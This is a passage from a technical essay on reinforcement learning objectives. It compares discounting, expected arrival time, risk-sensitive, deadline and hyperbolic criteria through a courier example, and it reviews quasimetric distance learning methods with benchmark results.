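Much of the gain comes from comparing fewer policies. If a policy is not optimal, the agent can improve it by changing its action in a single state, so it is enough to compare policies that differ in one state. This gives polynomials in ρ of degree at most n − 1, with much smaller coefficients than before. An argument of Cauchy's then shows that their positive roots cannot be too close to 0. Suppose z is a root between 0 and 1 and no coefficient is larger than H in absolute value. After dividing out any powers of z, the constant term is a nonzero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. The other terms must cancel it,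 and their sum is at most H(z + z² + …) = Hz/(1 − z) in absolute value. Hence Hz/(1 − z) ≥ 1, which gives z ≥ 1/(H + 1).

No bound of this kind can be much better in general, because some problems need a γ that close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the threshold for ρ is at most 1/((2W − 1)M^(n−1)). The agent can either stay put and earn nothing or repeatedly collect a reward at the risk of a permanent loss. The loss happens only after n − 1 unlucky draws in a row, each with probability 1/M, so the agent has to look extremely far ahead for it to outweigh the rewards. This example and the general bound still differ by a factor that grows roughly like 2^n, and Allamigeon and colleagues leave closing the gap as an open problem.

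The discount factor γ may also have to be extremely close to one when the agent only has to reach a goal. Suppose a shortcut leads to a dead end only if 30 fair coin tosses all come up tails, and the certain route takes 10 steps longer than the shortcut does on average. Under discounting, the certain route is better only when 1 − γ is below about 10^(−10).

Because the general bounds are so weak, practitioners usually choose γ by trial. Ayoub and colleagues suggest a bisection search for the smallest γ that keeps the accuracy of undiscounted training. The search checks accuracy directly, but it doesn't establish that γ is above the Blackwell discount factor.

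### What a high discount factor costs

Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest possible error by γ. In the worst case, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 690 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and 69,000 at γ = 0.9999. But the courier's journeys all end within 21 steps, so value iteration is exact for her problem after 21 sweeps, for any γ.

The guarantee for policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, also worsens in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), apart from a logarithmic factor. Linear programming scales better because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so their bound yields a polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell-optimal policies. For the courier, however, the algorithm would use a γ with about 2,500 decimal places.

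Learning from samples is harder. Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods whose complexity grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)³, a millionfold increase from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.9999. The scores also become hard to tell apart. At γ = 0.9999, routes of 10 and 11 steps score 0.9990 and 0.9989. Using a penalty of 1 per step instead makes that difference 10,000 times as large, but the values can then reach 10,000 in magnitude, and the learner has to estimate them accurately enough to detect a difference of about 1.

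In their grid problem, Dewanto and Gallagher found that Q-learning converged more slowly when γ was higher and settled on worse policies when γ was too low. They also cite a theoretical result by Petrik and Scherrer that favours a low γ when rewards are rare. Lowering γ may reduce the learner's estimation error by more than it increases the loss from pursuing the wrong objective. In that case, a γ below the Blackwell discount factor can produce a better learned policy, even though the exact solution at that γ would be worse.

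### Solving for expected time directly

An agent that wants the lowest expected time doesn't have to approximate it with a discount. Let J(s) be the smallest expected number of steps from state s to the goal. The next step counts as 1, and the remaining time depends on where that step leads, so J(goal) = 0 and, everywhere else,

J(s) = 1 + min Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′),

where the minimum is over actions a and the sum is over next states s′. This is the Bellman equation for a stochastic shortest path problem in which every step costs one unit. The courier is 9 steps from the house after her first step on the main road and 20 steps from it if she finds the gate shut. Her equation at the start is

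J = 1 + min(9, ½ × 0 + ½ × 20) = 10,

so she takes the main road.

Without a discount, the Bellman equation needs other conditions to have a unique solution. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) gives two for finite MDPs. At least one stationary policy must be proper (certain to reach the goal from every state), and every stationary policy that is not proper must have an infinite expected cost from at least one state. The equation then has exactly one solution, value iteration converges to it from any starting estimates, and taking the minimising action in each state is optimal.

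When every step costs 1, the second condition holds automatically, because any chance of never reaching the goal makes the expected number of steps infinite. The designer only has to check that a proper policy exists.

If every stationary policy is proper, we can also bound the speed of value iteration. Let τ(s) be the longest expected time to the goal from s under any policy, and suppose that the error at each state s is at most k times τ(s). Any action takes the agent to states where τ is on average at most τ(s) − 1, so after one sweep the error at s is at most k(τ(s) − 1). Each sweep therefore multiplies the bound on the ratio of error to τ by at most 1 − 1/D, where D is the largest value of τ. For the courier, D is 20, so this factor is 0.95. A discounted planner needs a γ above 0.9801 to find the same route, so its guaranteed rate of convergence is slower.

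If no proper policy exists, J is infinite in some states and the planner needs one of the criteria for unavoidable dead ends. The second condition can fail when some steps have zero cost. Suppose an agent can wait at cost 0 or go to the goal at cost 1. Its equation is J = min(J, 1), and every number up to 1 is a solution. Value iteration that starts from 0 stays at 0, and the policy that minimises cost under that value waits forever. If value iteration starts from 5, it moves to 1. If waiting has cost −1 instead, the equation becomes J = min(J − 1, 1), which has no finite solution because the agent can keep lowering its total cost by waiting longer.

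Without a discount, waiting also doesn't lower the return if the only reward comes on reaching the goal, so a designer who removes the discount should replace that reward with a negative reward at each step.

### When each arrival starts the task again

The case for expected time is strongest when the agent has to do the same task many times. Suppose the courier picks up a new parcel at the start as soon as she delivers the last one, and the gate is open half the time, independently for each parcel. If her journeys take T₁, T₂, … steps, she makes her kth delivery after T₁ + … + T_k steps. By the law of large numbers, this total divided by k approaches E[T], so her long-run number of deliveries per step is

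1/E[T].

In 1,100 steps she delivers 110 parcels by the main road and about 100 by the lane. Adding a fixed time for returning to the start would lower both delivery rates, but the main road's rate would still be higher.

At γ = 0.9 she would choose the lane for each parcel. But for every two parcels she delivers by the lane, she spends on average 1 step on the quick journey and 21 on the slow one. The slow journey also delays every later delivery, so each of its steps counts in full.

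Discounting the whole stream of deliveries doesn't correct this. If each delivery at step t is worth γ^t, the total is

E[γ^T]/(1 − E[γ^T]),

which ranks the routes exactly as E[γ^T] does. At γ = 0.9 the lane is worth 1.02 and the main road 0.54. Only as γ approaches 1 does this total, multiplied by 1 − γ, approach 1/E[T].

Dewanto and Gallagher represent repetition by adding a reset state from which the agent returns to the start. If the agent instead stayed in a terminal state with no reward, its long-run average reward would be zero under every policy, so the average couldn't distinguish a good policy from a bad one. With the reset state, the average can distinguish them without a discount factor. Their construction assumes that every stationary policy is certain to finish each attempt. Modirshanechi and colleagues also treat shortest-path and reward-rate objectives as members of one family,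 which their opportunity window generalises.

The argument holds only over many repetitions. In a shift of nine steps, the courier delivers about one parcel on average by the lane and none by the main road.

It also changes if failed attempts end and the agent then starts again. The long-run rate of success is then

p/[pL + (1 − p)F],

which includes the time spent on failures. Plan A succeeds 0.9 times per 109 steps and plan B 0.9 times per 10 steps, so plan B succeeds almost eleven times as often over a long period, even though plan A has the higher discounted score. But this rate counts only successes. If the courier could abandon a parcel at the shut gate and restart at once, she would deliver one parcel every two steps on average and lose half of all her parcels. When every parcel has to arrive, she needs a rule against abandoning them, and minimising E[T] then gives the highest delivery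 rate.

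## Objectives with other attitudes to timing risk

Minimising expected time makes the courier indifferent to how widely her arrival times vary. Suppose she has a third route, a bypass that always takes 12 steps. The lane ranks above the bypass under expected time, because it averages 11 steps, and also under discounted arrival at every γ. An employer whose customers wait at home might still prefer the bypass, because half of the customers she serves by the lane wait 21 steps. To make the courier choose the bypass, the employer needs an objective that penalises variation in arrival time.

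### Reversing the sign of the exponent

The discounted score is the average of e^(−λT), where λ = −ln γ. The simplest risk-averse alternative reverses the sign in the exponent and minimises

E[e^(λT)], with λ > 0.

Each further step of delay now costs more than the one before, so a late arrival does more harm than an equally early one does good. The equivalent certain time is

c = ln E[e^(λT)]/λ = E[T] + λVar(T)/2 + λ²κ₃/6 + …

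The variance now increases c instead of reducing it. The κ₃ term has the same sign as under discounting, so both kinds of agent dislike a long tail of late arrivals.

If e^λ = 1/0.95, the reciprocal of γ = 0.95, the courier's gamble is equivalent to a certain time of 13.5 steps, compared with 8.5 under discounting, so she takes the bypass. She prefers the bypass to the lane whenever λ is above about 0.02.

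The stuck door, which opens with probability 0.1 at each push, shows a difficulty that the lane doesn't. If x is the average of e^(λT) for an agent that pushes until the door opens, then

x = e^λ(0.1 + 0.9x), so x = 0.1/(e^(−λ) − 0.9).

At e^λ = 1/0.95 this gives x = 2, and c is again 13.5 steps, against an average of 10. As λ rises, c grows without limit:

| e^λ | Equivalent certain time of the door |
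|---|---|
| 1/0.95 | 13.5 |
| 1/0.91 | 24.4 |
| 1/0.901 | 44.2 |
| 1/0.9 or more | infinite |

With each push, the chance that the door stays shut is multiplied by 0.9, while the penalty for the delay is multiplied by e^λ. The average penalty therefore diverges once e^λ reaches 1/0.9. For larger values of e^λ, the equation for x still has a solution, but it is meaningless. For example, at e^λ = 1/0.85 the solution is −2, although the penalty is always positive.

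### When the risk-averse score is finite

Infinite scores cause the same problem here as dead ends do for expected time, and they can occur even when the agent is certain to reach the goal. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2012) gives an example with two actions. Each reaches the goal with probability ½ and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, but one costs 1 per attempt and the other costs 2. With e^λ = 2, always choosing either action gives an infinite score, so the objective ranks the two policies equally, although the first costs less for any number of attempts.

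Their conditions depend on the signs of the rewards. If no reward is positive, as with a penalty per step, a policy's score (its average exponential utility) always exists, though it may be minus infinity. A risk-seeking agent's best score is then always finite, and a risk-averse agent's is finite if at least one policy has a finite score from every state. If no reward is negative, the risk-averse agent's score is always finite, and the condition for the risk-seeking agent is that every policy has a finite score. With mixed signs the score may not exist, because the running total may never settle, as when an agent alternately gains 1 and loses 1.

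*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, by Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément, allows both positive and negative rewards by assuming that the process eventually stops under every stationary policy. It maximises the entropic risk measure, which equals −c when the reward is −1 per step. If the best value of this measure is finite, some deterministic stationary policy attains it.

They also give an exact test of whether a given stationary policy has a finite score. The test uses a matrix of the transition probabilities between unfinished states, each multiplied by the exponential cost of that step. The score is finite only if the matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute value is below 1. For the door, the matrix has the single entry 0.9e^λ, which gives the threshold in the table.

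The computation closely resembles ordinary planning. Value iteration works if it starts from zero, and linear programming works too. Policy iteration needs a first policy with a finite score, and Su and colleagues have no practical way to find one.

Under this kind of risk aversion, discounting is no longer equivalent to a random deadline. Suppose one process charges 1 per step forever, with a discount factor of 0.9, and another charges an undiscounted 1 per step but stops with probability 0.1 after each step. Both totals average 10. The first is always exactly 10, so a risk-averse agent also values it at 10. The second is the door example, which the agent values at 13.5 when e^λ = 1/0.95 and considers infinitely bad when e^λ = 1/0.9. Su and colleagues conclude that a discount factor is the wrong way to model random termination when the objective is risk-averse.

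Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of a score f(T) that falls as the arrival time T grows. No choice of f, even one gentler than the exponential, can make the agent averse to timing risk at every delay and also keep the penalty for failure finite. If f is concave or linear everywhere, its rate of fall never slows, so it has no lower limit, and any chance of never arriving makes the expected score minus infinity. If f does have a lower limit, it must curve upwards somewhere, and the agent seeks timing risk at those delays.

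### Meeting a deadline

Maximizing the probability of arriving by step K avoids infinite scores because every failure scores 0. This objective's attitude to risk depends on K, so the courier's choice switches from the gamble to the safe route when K goes from 9 to 10.

A deadline objective also doesn't account for how early or late the agent arrives. With K = 21, the courier has no reason to prefer arriving at step 10 to arriving at step 21, and with K = 20, arriving at step 21 is as bad as never arriving. This objective suits a parcel that must catch a train, but not a parcel for a customer who wants it soon.

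Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, study the same objective for general costs, with a delivery truck as one of their examples. They combine the state with the unspent budget. For unit steps, let Q(s, b) be the best chance of reaching the goal from s with b steps left. At the goal Q is 1, elsewhere it is 0 when b = 0, and otherwise

Q(s, b) = max Σ p(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, b − 1),

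where the maximum is over actions a. Each step reduces b, so the planner can work upwards from b = 0 in a single pass without waiting for estimates to converge. The price is a larger table. For the courier with K = 20, it has up to 31 × 21 = 651 entries instead of 31.

Hou and colleagues offer two ways to fill it in. One visits only the combinations that the agent could reach from the start. The other finds a policy for every budget up to the limit. This takes more computation, but the results remain useful if the deadline changes on the way. Neither method requires a policy that is certain to reach the goal.

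### Variance penalties and the worst outcomes

A designer could penalise the variance directly and minimise

E[T] + kVar(T).

The courier's gamble scores 11 + 100k, so she prefers the bypass for any k above 0.01. The formula resembles the first two terms of the exponential objective's series expansion, but without the remaining terms, a route can score worse because it sometimes arrives early. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, and another takes 1 or 10 with equal probability. The second is never later, yet at k = 0.25 it scores 10.6, which is worse than the first route's 10.

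The penalty can also reward deliberate delay. If the courier must use the lane and k = 0.25, her best plan is to wait 16 steps outside the house whenever the gate is open. She then arrives at step 17 or 21, which lowers her score from 36 to 20. Once she finds the gate open, waiting only delays that parcel, but her original plan still requires it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the gamble, CVaR is 21 steps when α is at most ½, and 1 + 10/α steps when α is larger. The courier therefore prefers the bypass when α is below 10/11. An earlier arrival never increases CVaR, but at α = ½ CVaR doesn't depend on the better half of the outcomes.

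Both objectives require a search. The variance is the smallest value of E[(T − m)²] over all numbers m, and CVaR is the smallest value of

m + E[max(T − m, 0)]/α.

For each trial value of m, the planner solves a problem in which the best action depends on the state and the elapsed time, and then it picks the best m. Su and colleagues recommend entropic value at risk (EVaR) as a cheaper substitute. For arrival times, it is the smallest value over λ > 0 of

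[ln E[e^(λT)] + ln(1/α)]/λ.

Each trial λ gives an exponential problem with a stationary solution, so the final policy is stationary too. For the courier's gamble at α = 0.9, EVaR is 15.5 steps and CVaR is 12.1, although Su and colleagues describe EVaR as a close approximation to CVaR at the same α.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Another way to take long delays more seriously is to replace γ^T with the hyperbolic score

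E[1/(1 + kT)].

This is a simple case of the curve that results when the agent doesn't know the size of a constant hazard. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) takes this case from Sozou, who assumes that the agent's beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean k.

With k = 1/9, the first step of delay reduces value by the same proportion as with γ = 0.9. Each later step reduces it by a smaller proportion, so late arrivals keep more of their value and differences between them still matter. As before, the next table varies the route around the courier's gate.

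| Arrival time if the gate is shut | Equivalent certain time, exponential | Equivalent certain time, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 21 steps | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 100 steps | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 7.6 | 11.0 |

If the way round takes a million steps, the hyperbolic courier takes the 10-step main road, while the exponential courier still tries the lane. But in the first row, the hyperbolic courier is more risk-seeking than the exponential one.

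The curve is still convex, with a second derivative of 2k²/(1 + kt)³, so the agent is risk-seeking about timing. The same holds for any constant hazard of unknown size, because the discount curve is then an average of exponential curves, and an average of convex curves is convex.

Exponential and hyperbolic discounting differ in how strongly they favor timing risk at each delay. The strength of this preference at a given delay can be measured by dividing the discount function's second derivative by the absolute value of its first. This ratio is λ at every delay for an exponential and 2k/(1 + kt) for a hyperbola, which starts near twice the matching λ and then declines. With k = 1/9 and γ = 0.9, the two ratios are equal at about step 10.

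Liang and colleagues compare exponential and hyperbolic discount curves for their investor. In their main numerical example, she starts with 60% of the price of her goal, can invest in one stock, and has a deadline at time 10. If she misses the deadline, she gets some satisfaction from the part she has funded. They simulate 500,000 price paths for each discount curve, at k = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and set each exponential curve equal to its hyperbolic counterpart at time 1.

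A higher k raises both the probability of reaching the goal by time 2 and the probability of missing the deadline. But the effect on success depends on where she starts. With half the time left, a higher k improves her chance if she is far from the goal and reduces it if she is close.

Liang and colleagues link this spread of outcomes to the convexity of the discount curve. Convexity can't be the whole explanation, because at k = 0.1 the hyperbolic curve implies a greater local appetite for timing risk throughout the ten periods, yet the hyperbolic investor holds less stock. The simulations also don't isolate the effect of convexity, since raising k increases impatience and lowers the value of a partly funded goal at the deadline.

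A deadline also makes it possible to model investors who dislike timing risk, because a discount function that only has to cover times up to 10 can be concave throughout without reaching zero. Liang and colleagues solve one such case exactly.

### When elapsed time matters

Because of the delta property, steps already spent don't affect the choice under expected time or either exponential objective, but they can under most other objectives.

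With a deadline of 20 steps, a courier who reaches the junction at step 5 has 15 steps left and should take the main road, which is the safe route. If she reaches it at step 12, she has 8 left and should try the lane, because the main road can no longer get her there in time. Her risk-taking is the reverse of what Hou and colleagues suggest, which is that an agent can take risks while it has spent little and should avoid them near the limit.

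With CVaR, the planner's cutoff m has a similar effect. A courier choosing between the lane and the bypass takes the bypass if she has 3 to 21 steps left before the cutoff. With fewer than 3 steps left, or after the cutoff, she takes the lane, because nearly every step of delay then counts in full and the lane is shorter on average.

Hyperbolic discounting makes an agent more patient as time passes. After s steps, a further delay of t is worth 1/(1 + k(s + t)), which is proportional to 1/(1 + k′t) with

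k′ = k/(1 + ks).

With k = 1/9, the courier tries the lane if she reaches the junction before step 80 and takes the main road if she gets there later.

This assumes that she measures every delay from the start of the journey. If she instead measures delays from each new decision, she always uses k = 1/9 and always tries the lane, even when her original plan was to take the main road. Liang and colleagues keep measuring from the original start, so their investor never has a reason to abandon her plan. *Decoupling Time and Risk* criticises the method of Fedus and colleagues because its policy depends only on the state, which amounts to measuring delays from each new decision.

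An agent can act optimally using only the state if it maximizes expected discounted reward, or if it applies exponential utility to undiscounted rewards. Liu and Koenig note that if it applies exponential utility to discounted rewards, every optimal policy may be non-stationary, so the best action can depend on elapsed time as well as the state. Discounting shrinks the rewards still to come, which makes the agent effectively less risk-averse over time. At γ = 0.9, a risk aversion of 0.05 at the start is equivalent to about 0.006 after 20 steps.

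Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, show that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that becomes stationary after a finite number of steps. If the initial risk aversion is small enough, some optimal policy is stationary from the beginning.

The table gathers the courier's choices at the start of her journey.

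| Objective | Lane or main road (10 steps) | Lane or bypass (12 steps) | What the best action depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time | Main road | Lane | State |
| Risk-averse exponential, e^λ = 1/0.95 | Main road | Bypass | State |
| Deadline, K = 10 | Main road | Lane | State and steps left |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.25 | Main road | Bypass | State and elapsed time |
| CVaR, α = ½ | Main road | Bypass | State and elapsed time |
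| Hyperbolic, k = 1/9 | Lane | Lane | State and elapsed time |

### Setting patience and timing risk separately

When there is only one goal, an agent's patience with delays of known length doesn't affect its choices, because every agent that wants to arrive soon prefers the shorter delay. Patience matters when the agent chooses between goals of different value. A designer may then want one parameter for how much delay lowers a goal's value and another for the agent's attitude to variation in the delay.

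Mu and colleagues find all the ways to do this that satisfy a short list of conditions. More reward is better, earlier is better, small changes in a certain date don't cause jumps in preference, and adding the same independent delay to two options never changes the choice between them. Every such preference has the form

u(x) × e^(−rΦ(T)),

where u(x) is the value of reward x, r is the discount rate for certain delays, and Φ(T) is the equivalent certain time. Φ must be what they call a monotone additive statistic, meaning that later arrival never lowers it and that it adds up over independent delays.

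The theorem says that every Φ of this kind is a weighted average of the exponential equivalents

K_a(T) = ln E[e^(aT)]/a,

with a ranging over negative and positive numbers. K₀ is the expected time, and at the extremes K_a becomes the earliest or the latest possible arrival. Putting all the weight on a = −r gives ordinary discounting, all the weight on 0 gives γ^(E[T]), and all the weight on a positive a gives an agent that is impatient but averse to timing risk.

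For example, suppose a parcel loses 10% of its value with each step of a delay known in advance, and let Φ use e^a = 1/0.95. The lane's gamble is then equivalent to a known delay of 13.5 steps, and the bypass to one of 12. The courier would take the lane only if the parcel delivered that way were worth at least 17% more than the one delivered by the bypass.

Spreading the weight over several values of a allows mixed attitudes to timing risk. Mu and colleagues describe someone who prefers a certain wait of 1 day to a gamble with a 1% chance of waiting 100 days and a 99% chance of no wait. The same person prefers a gamble with a 99% chance of waiting 100 days and a 1% chance of no wait to a certain wait of 99 days. Each gamble has the same average wait as its certain alternative. With half the weight on a = 1 and half on a = −1, the first gamble is equivalent to a certain wait of 47.7 days,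 which is worse than 1 day, and the second to 52.3 days, which is better than 99.

These mixtures violate independence, the principle that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on what would have happened if a coin had landed differently. With half the weight on a = 0.2 and half on a = −0.2, the lane counts as 11 steps, so the courier prefers it to the bypass. Now suppose she first tosses a coin, and on heads a neighbour delivers the parcel in 1 step. Before the toss, a plan to take the bypass on tails counts as 6.5 steps overall and a plan to take the lane counts as 8.4, so she prefers the bypass. After tails, she prefers the lane again. A planner that works backwards one decision at a time would therefore miss the plan she prefers at the start. This conflict disappears only when all the weight is on a single a.

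*Decoupling Time and Risk* separates the settings differently, by applying a risk measure to the discounted reward. Its grid has six targets, and reaching target n takes 2n moves. In order, they pay 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, a certain 20, 70 or 20, and 40 or 30, with even odds in each pair. The agent values a discounted reward G at −ln E[e^(−βG)]/β, where a larger β means more aversion to risk. The best target and its value are:

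| Attitude to reward risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Target 2 (17.92) | Target 1 (10.00) |
| β = 0.5 | Target 3 (4.65) | Target 5 (3.23) |
| β = 1.5 | Target 4 (4.19) | Target 6 (2.79) |

The effect is strong for Target 2, whose discounted reward is either 35.84 or 0. A risk-neutral agent values it at 17.92, while an agent with β = 1.5 values it at 0.46.

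Arrival times in this grid are certain, so the table separates patience from reward risk and contains no timing risk. The same measure can be applied to the courier, whose discounted reward is γ^T. At γ = 0.9, she switches from the lane to the 10-step main road when β exceeds about 2.2. If the parcel is worth 10 instead of 1, she switches when β exceeds about 0.22, so a designer who changes the units of reward also has to change β.

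She is averse to timing risk only for early arrivals. The score is concave in the arrival time while γ^t is above 1/β and convex afterwards, so she seeks timing risk at longer delays. With β = 5 and γ = 0.9, the change comes at about step 15.

The paper proves a related result for long horizons. With smooth, strictly increasing utilities and a discount that shrinks fast enough, the agent's choices become risk-neutral about reward as time passes. For the measure used in the grid, switching to a risk-neutral, exponentially discounted policy at a late step loses at most

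βR²D²/8,

where R is the range of possible rewards per step and D is the sum of the remaining discount weights. D is infinite for the plain hyperbolic curve, so the result requires a modified version that becomes exponential at long delays. In a goal-reaching problem, an agent that has become neutral about discounted reward is risk-seeking about the time still to go.

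## Experiments with learning systems

The agents so far knew every probability in their MDPs. A learning system has to work from experience instead, often a fixed set of recorded runs. Many such systems learn a distance from each state to each goal, then pick actions that shorten it. When outcomes are random, so is the arrival time, and the designer has to choose one number to summarise it. That choice determines what the agent optimises.

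### A distance made from the discounted score

Myers and colleagues say that hitting times, also called arrival times, fail as distances in random environments, a finding they credit to *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023). They want a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from s to g is never more than the distance from s to a waypoint w plus the distance from w to g. A learning system can use this to combine runs. If one recorded run goes from A to B and another from B to C, the inequality sets an upper limit on the distance from A to C, even if no run went from A to C.

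Their successor distance is

d(s, g) = −ln M(s, g),

where M(s, g) is the highest discounted-arrival score that any policy achieves from s to g. This is λ times the equivalent certain time under the best policy. At γ = 0.9 the courier's distance to the house is 0.684, and dividing by λ = 0.105 gives the familiar 6.5 steps.

To prove the triangle inequality, send the agent to w by the best policy for reaching w, and from there to g by the best policy for reaching g. Let T₁ be the time it takes to reach w and T₂ the further time to g. The agent may pass through g on its way to w, so its arrival time T is at most T₁ + T₂, and

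γ^T ≥ γ^(T₁) × γ^(T₂).

What happens after the agent reaches w doesn't depend on how long it took to get there, so the right-hand side averages M(s, w) × M(w, g). Runs that never reach w contribute zero to it. The agent's plan isn't stationary, because it switches at w, but some stationary policy scores at least as well. Hence

M(s, g) ≥ M(s, w) × M(w, g),

and taking −ln of both sides gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

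The distance from a state to itself is 0. Between two different states it is at least λ, because the agent needs at least one step. The distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back, as it should, since sliding down a mountain is easier than climbing it. A distance with these properties that also obeys the triangle inequality is called a quasimetric.

The two sides of the inequality can differ widely. In one of Myers and colleagues' examples, a process moves from state 1 to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and then to state 4. The distance from 1 to 4 is 2λ, but the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 add up to 2λ + ln 2, because the process may miss state 2. At γ = 0.9, ln 2 is equivalent to 6.6 steps. The two sides are equal when the agent is certain to pass through the waypoint.

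### Expected time obeys the inequality too

The same proof works for expected time. Let D(s, g) be the lowest expected number of steps from s to g. If the agent travels by way of w, it needs at most T₁ + T₂ steps, which average D(s, w) + D(w, g). The best policy can't be slower than that, so

D(s, g) ≤ D(s, w) + D(w, g).

If either term on the right is infinite, the inequality holds trivially. Randomness alone therefore doesn't stop arrival times from serving as distances.

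The average number of steps over successful runs, which has already turned out to reward the wrong behaviour, can also violate the triangle inequality. Suppose the only action at s leads with equal probability to w in one step or onto a path that reaches the goal g at step 1,000 without passing through w. The goal is one step from w. Over successful runs, the agent averages 1 step from s to w and 1 step from w to g, but 501 steps from s to g. A system that estimates distances this way and also enforces the triangle inequality will get some of them badly wrong.

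Deadlines also fail. If w is 8 steps from s and g is 8 steps beyond w, an agent with a 10-step deadline is certain to complete either leg in time but cannot complete the whole 16-step journey.

| Possible distance from s to g | Triangle inequality | Infinite when |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected time | Holds | Every policy may fail |
| −ln of the highest discounted score | Holds | The agent can't reach g |
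| −ln of the highest chance of ever arriving | Holds, but distinct states can be at distance 0 | The agent can't reach g |
| −ln of the highest chance of meeting a fixed deadline | Can fail | The agent can't reach g in time |
| Lowest average over successful runs | Can fail | The agent can't reach g |

The risk-averse exponential score satisfies the triangle inequality for the same reason as the discounted score, because both turn a sum of times into a product. So the triangle inequality is no reason to prefer discounting to expected time. The advantage of the successor distance is that it usually stays finite when some runs fail, but Myers and colleagues note that it may be infinite in environments where an agent can't reach every state from every other.

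*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) says that "temporal distance" usually means the expected number of steps, and that every temporal distance obeys the triangle inequality. The lowest expected time does obey it, but the average time over successful runs, which is also an estimate of transit time, need not.

### Learning the distance from recorded runs

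To learn the successor distance, Myers and colleagues use contrastive learning. The system draws a state from a recorded run and a second state that occurs later in the same run, with a geometrically distributed gap between them. It then trains a network to tell these real futures from states that it has drawn from elsewhere. With enough data, the network's output for state s and goal g approaches

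f(s, g) = ln[p(g | s)/(C × p(g))],

where p(g | s) is the chance of being at g after the random gap, p(g) is how common g is among all the sampled futures, and C is a constant. Subtracting f(s, g) from f(g, g) cancels C and p(g) and leaves ln[p(g | g)/p(g | s)]. By the factorisation of discounted visitation, this is −ln E[γ^T].

The random gap acts as the random deadline, so nobody has to choose a reward. The discount is still present in the distribution of the gaps.

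The system then needs a network whose output obeys the triangle inequality whatever its weights are. One simple design assigns each state x a list of numbers h₁(x), h₂(x), … and defines the distance from x to y as the largest of the differences hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y), or 0 if they are all negative. For each i, the difference from x to z is the sum of the differences from x to y and from y to z, so the distance from x to z can't exceed the sum of the distances from x to y and from y to z. The network that Myers and colleagues use adds a symmetric term to this distance.

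The first experiment tested whether Contrastive Metric Distillation could learn to navigate a two-dimensional space from four types of recorded runs. Many pairs of places never occurred on the same run. The method reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method.

Myers and colleagues also tested the method on six data sets for a simulated walking robot in mazes. One version had a higher success rate than every earlier method on all six, by 1.5 to 20 percentage points. They compared each method's best result during 500,000 training steps, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

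Contrastive RL, an earlier method, starts from the same contrastive features but lacks the special network. Its lower scores are good evidence that the triangle inequality helps. They don't help in choosing between discounting and expected time, because both methods learn from discounted visits.

Myers and colleagues read the comparison with Quasimetric RL as evidence that a distance should be well defined under randomness, but the methods differ in more than their distances. Kobanda, Radji and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, describe Quasimetric RL as using a different family of networks and a different way of choosing actions. They call its policy learning brittle because it relies on simulated steps from a learned model, whose errors accumulate over long journeys. A system with this weakness can score badly even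 if its distance is good.

### One line of the training rule

The objective can depend on a single line of the training rule, the one that combines the distances from the possible next states.

As Kobanda and colleagues describe it, Quasimetric RL limits the distance across each recorded transition to at most one step and otherwise pushes states as far apart as it can. Because the distances obey the triangle inequality, the distance to a goal is then the length of the shortest chain of recorded transitions. If some recorded courier found the gate open, the house is one step from the start, even if the gate is open only once in a thousand attempts. The distance is therefore the earliest possible arrival time, which is the limit of discounting as γ goes to 0. In practice, training tolerates small violations of the one-step limit on average, so very rare transitions may have less effect on the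 distance.

Temporal Metric Distillation, the method in the 2025 paper by Myers and colleagues, instead requires that

e^(−d((s, a), g)) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) e^(−d(s′, g)),

where d((s, a), g) is the distance to g after choosing action a in state s. Since e^(−d) is a discounted-arrival score, this is the ordinary one-step equation for E[γ^T]. A designer who wanted expected time would average the distances themselves and add 1.

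For the courier, with distances in steps, the rules give:

| How the next states combine | Lane | Main road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the smallest distance | 1 | 10 | Lane |
| Average γ^d, γ = 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | Lane |
| Average γ^d, γ = 0.995 | 10.7 | 10 | Main road |
| Average d | 11 | 10 | Main road |

The method also finds the best action without searching. It sets the distance from a state s to each pair (s, a) to zero. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) is then at most d((s, a), g) for every action a, so the state is no further from the goal than its best action. The paper proves that if the recorded runs cover all states and actions, repeatedly applying these rules leads to the successor distance of the best policy, not just that of the policy that produced the data.

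### Mazes with random portals

The 2025 paper tests this method on OGBench, a benchmark in which systems learn from recorded runs how to reach goals. Some of its mazes contain portals that move the agent at random. The table gives success rates in percent for three portal data sets, averaged over five tasks and six training runs. The agent is a point in one data set and a simulated walking robot in the other two. In the last column, the robot receives only images as input. The "stitch" data test whether a system can combine separate runs.

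| Method | Point, stitch | Robot, explore | Robot with images, stitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Metric Distillation | 29.3 | **49.6** | **38.5** |
| Contrastive Metric Distillation | 15.7 | 0.2 | 36.0 |
| Contrastive RL | 4.1 | 19.5 | 31.7 |
| Quasimetric RL | 8.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
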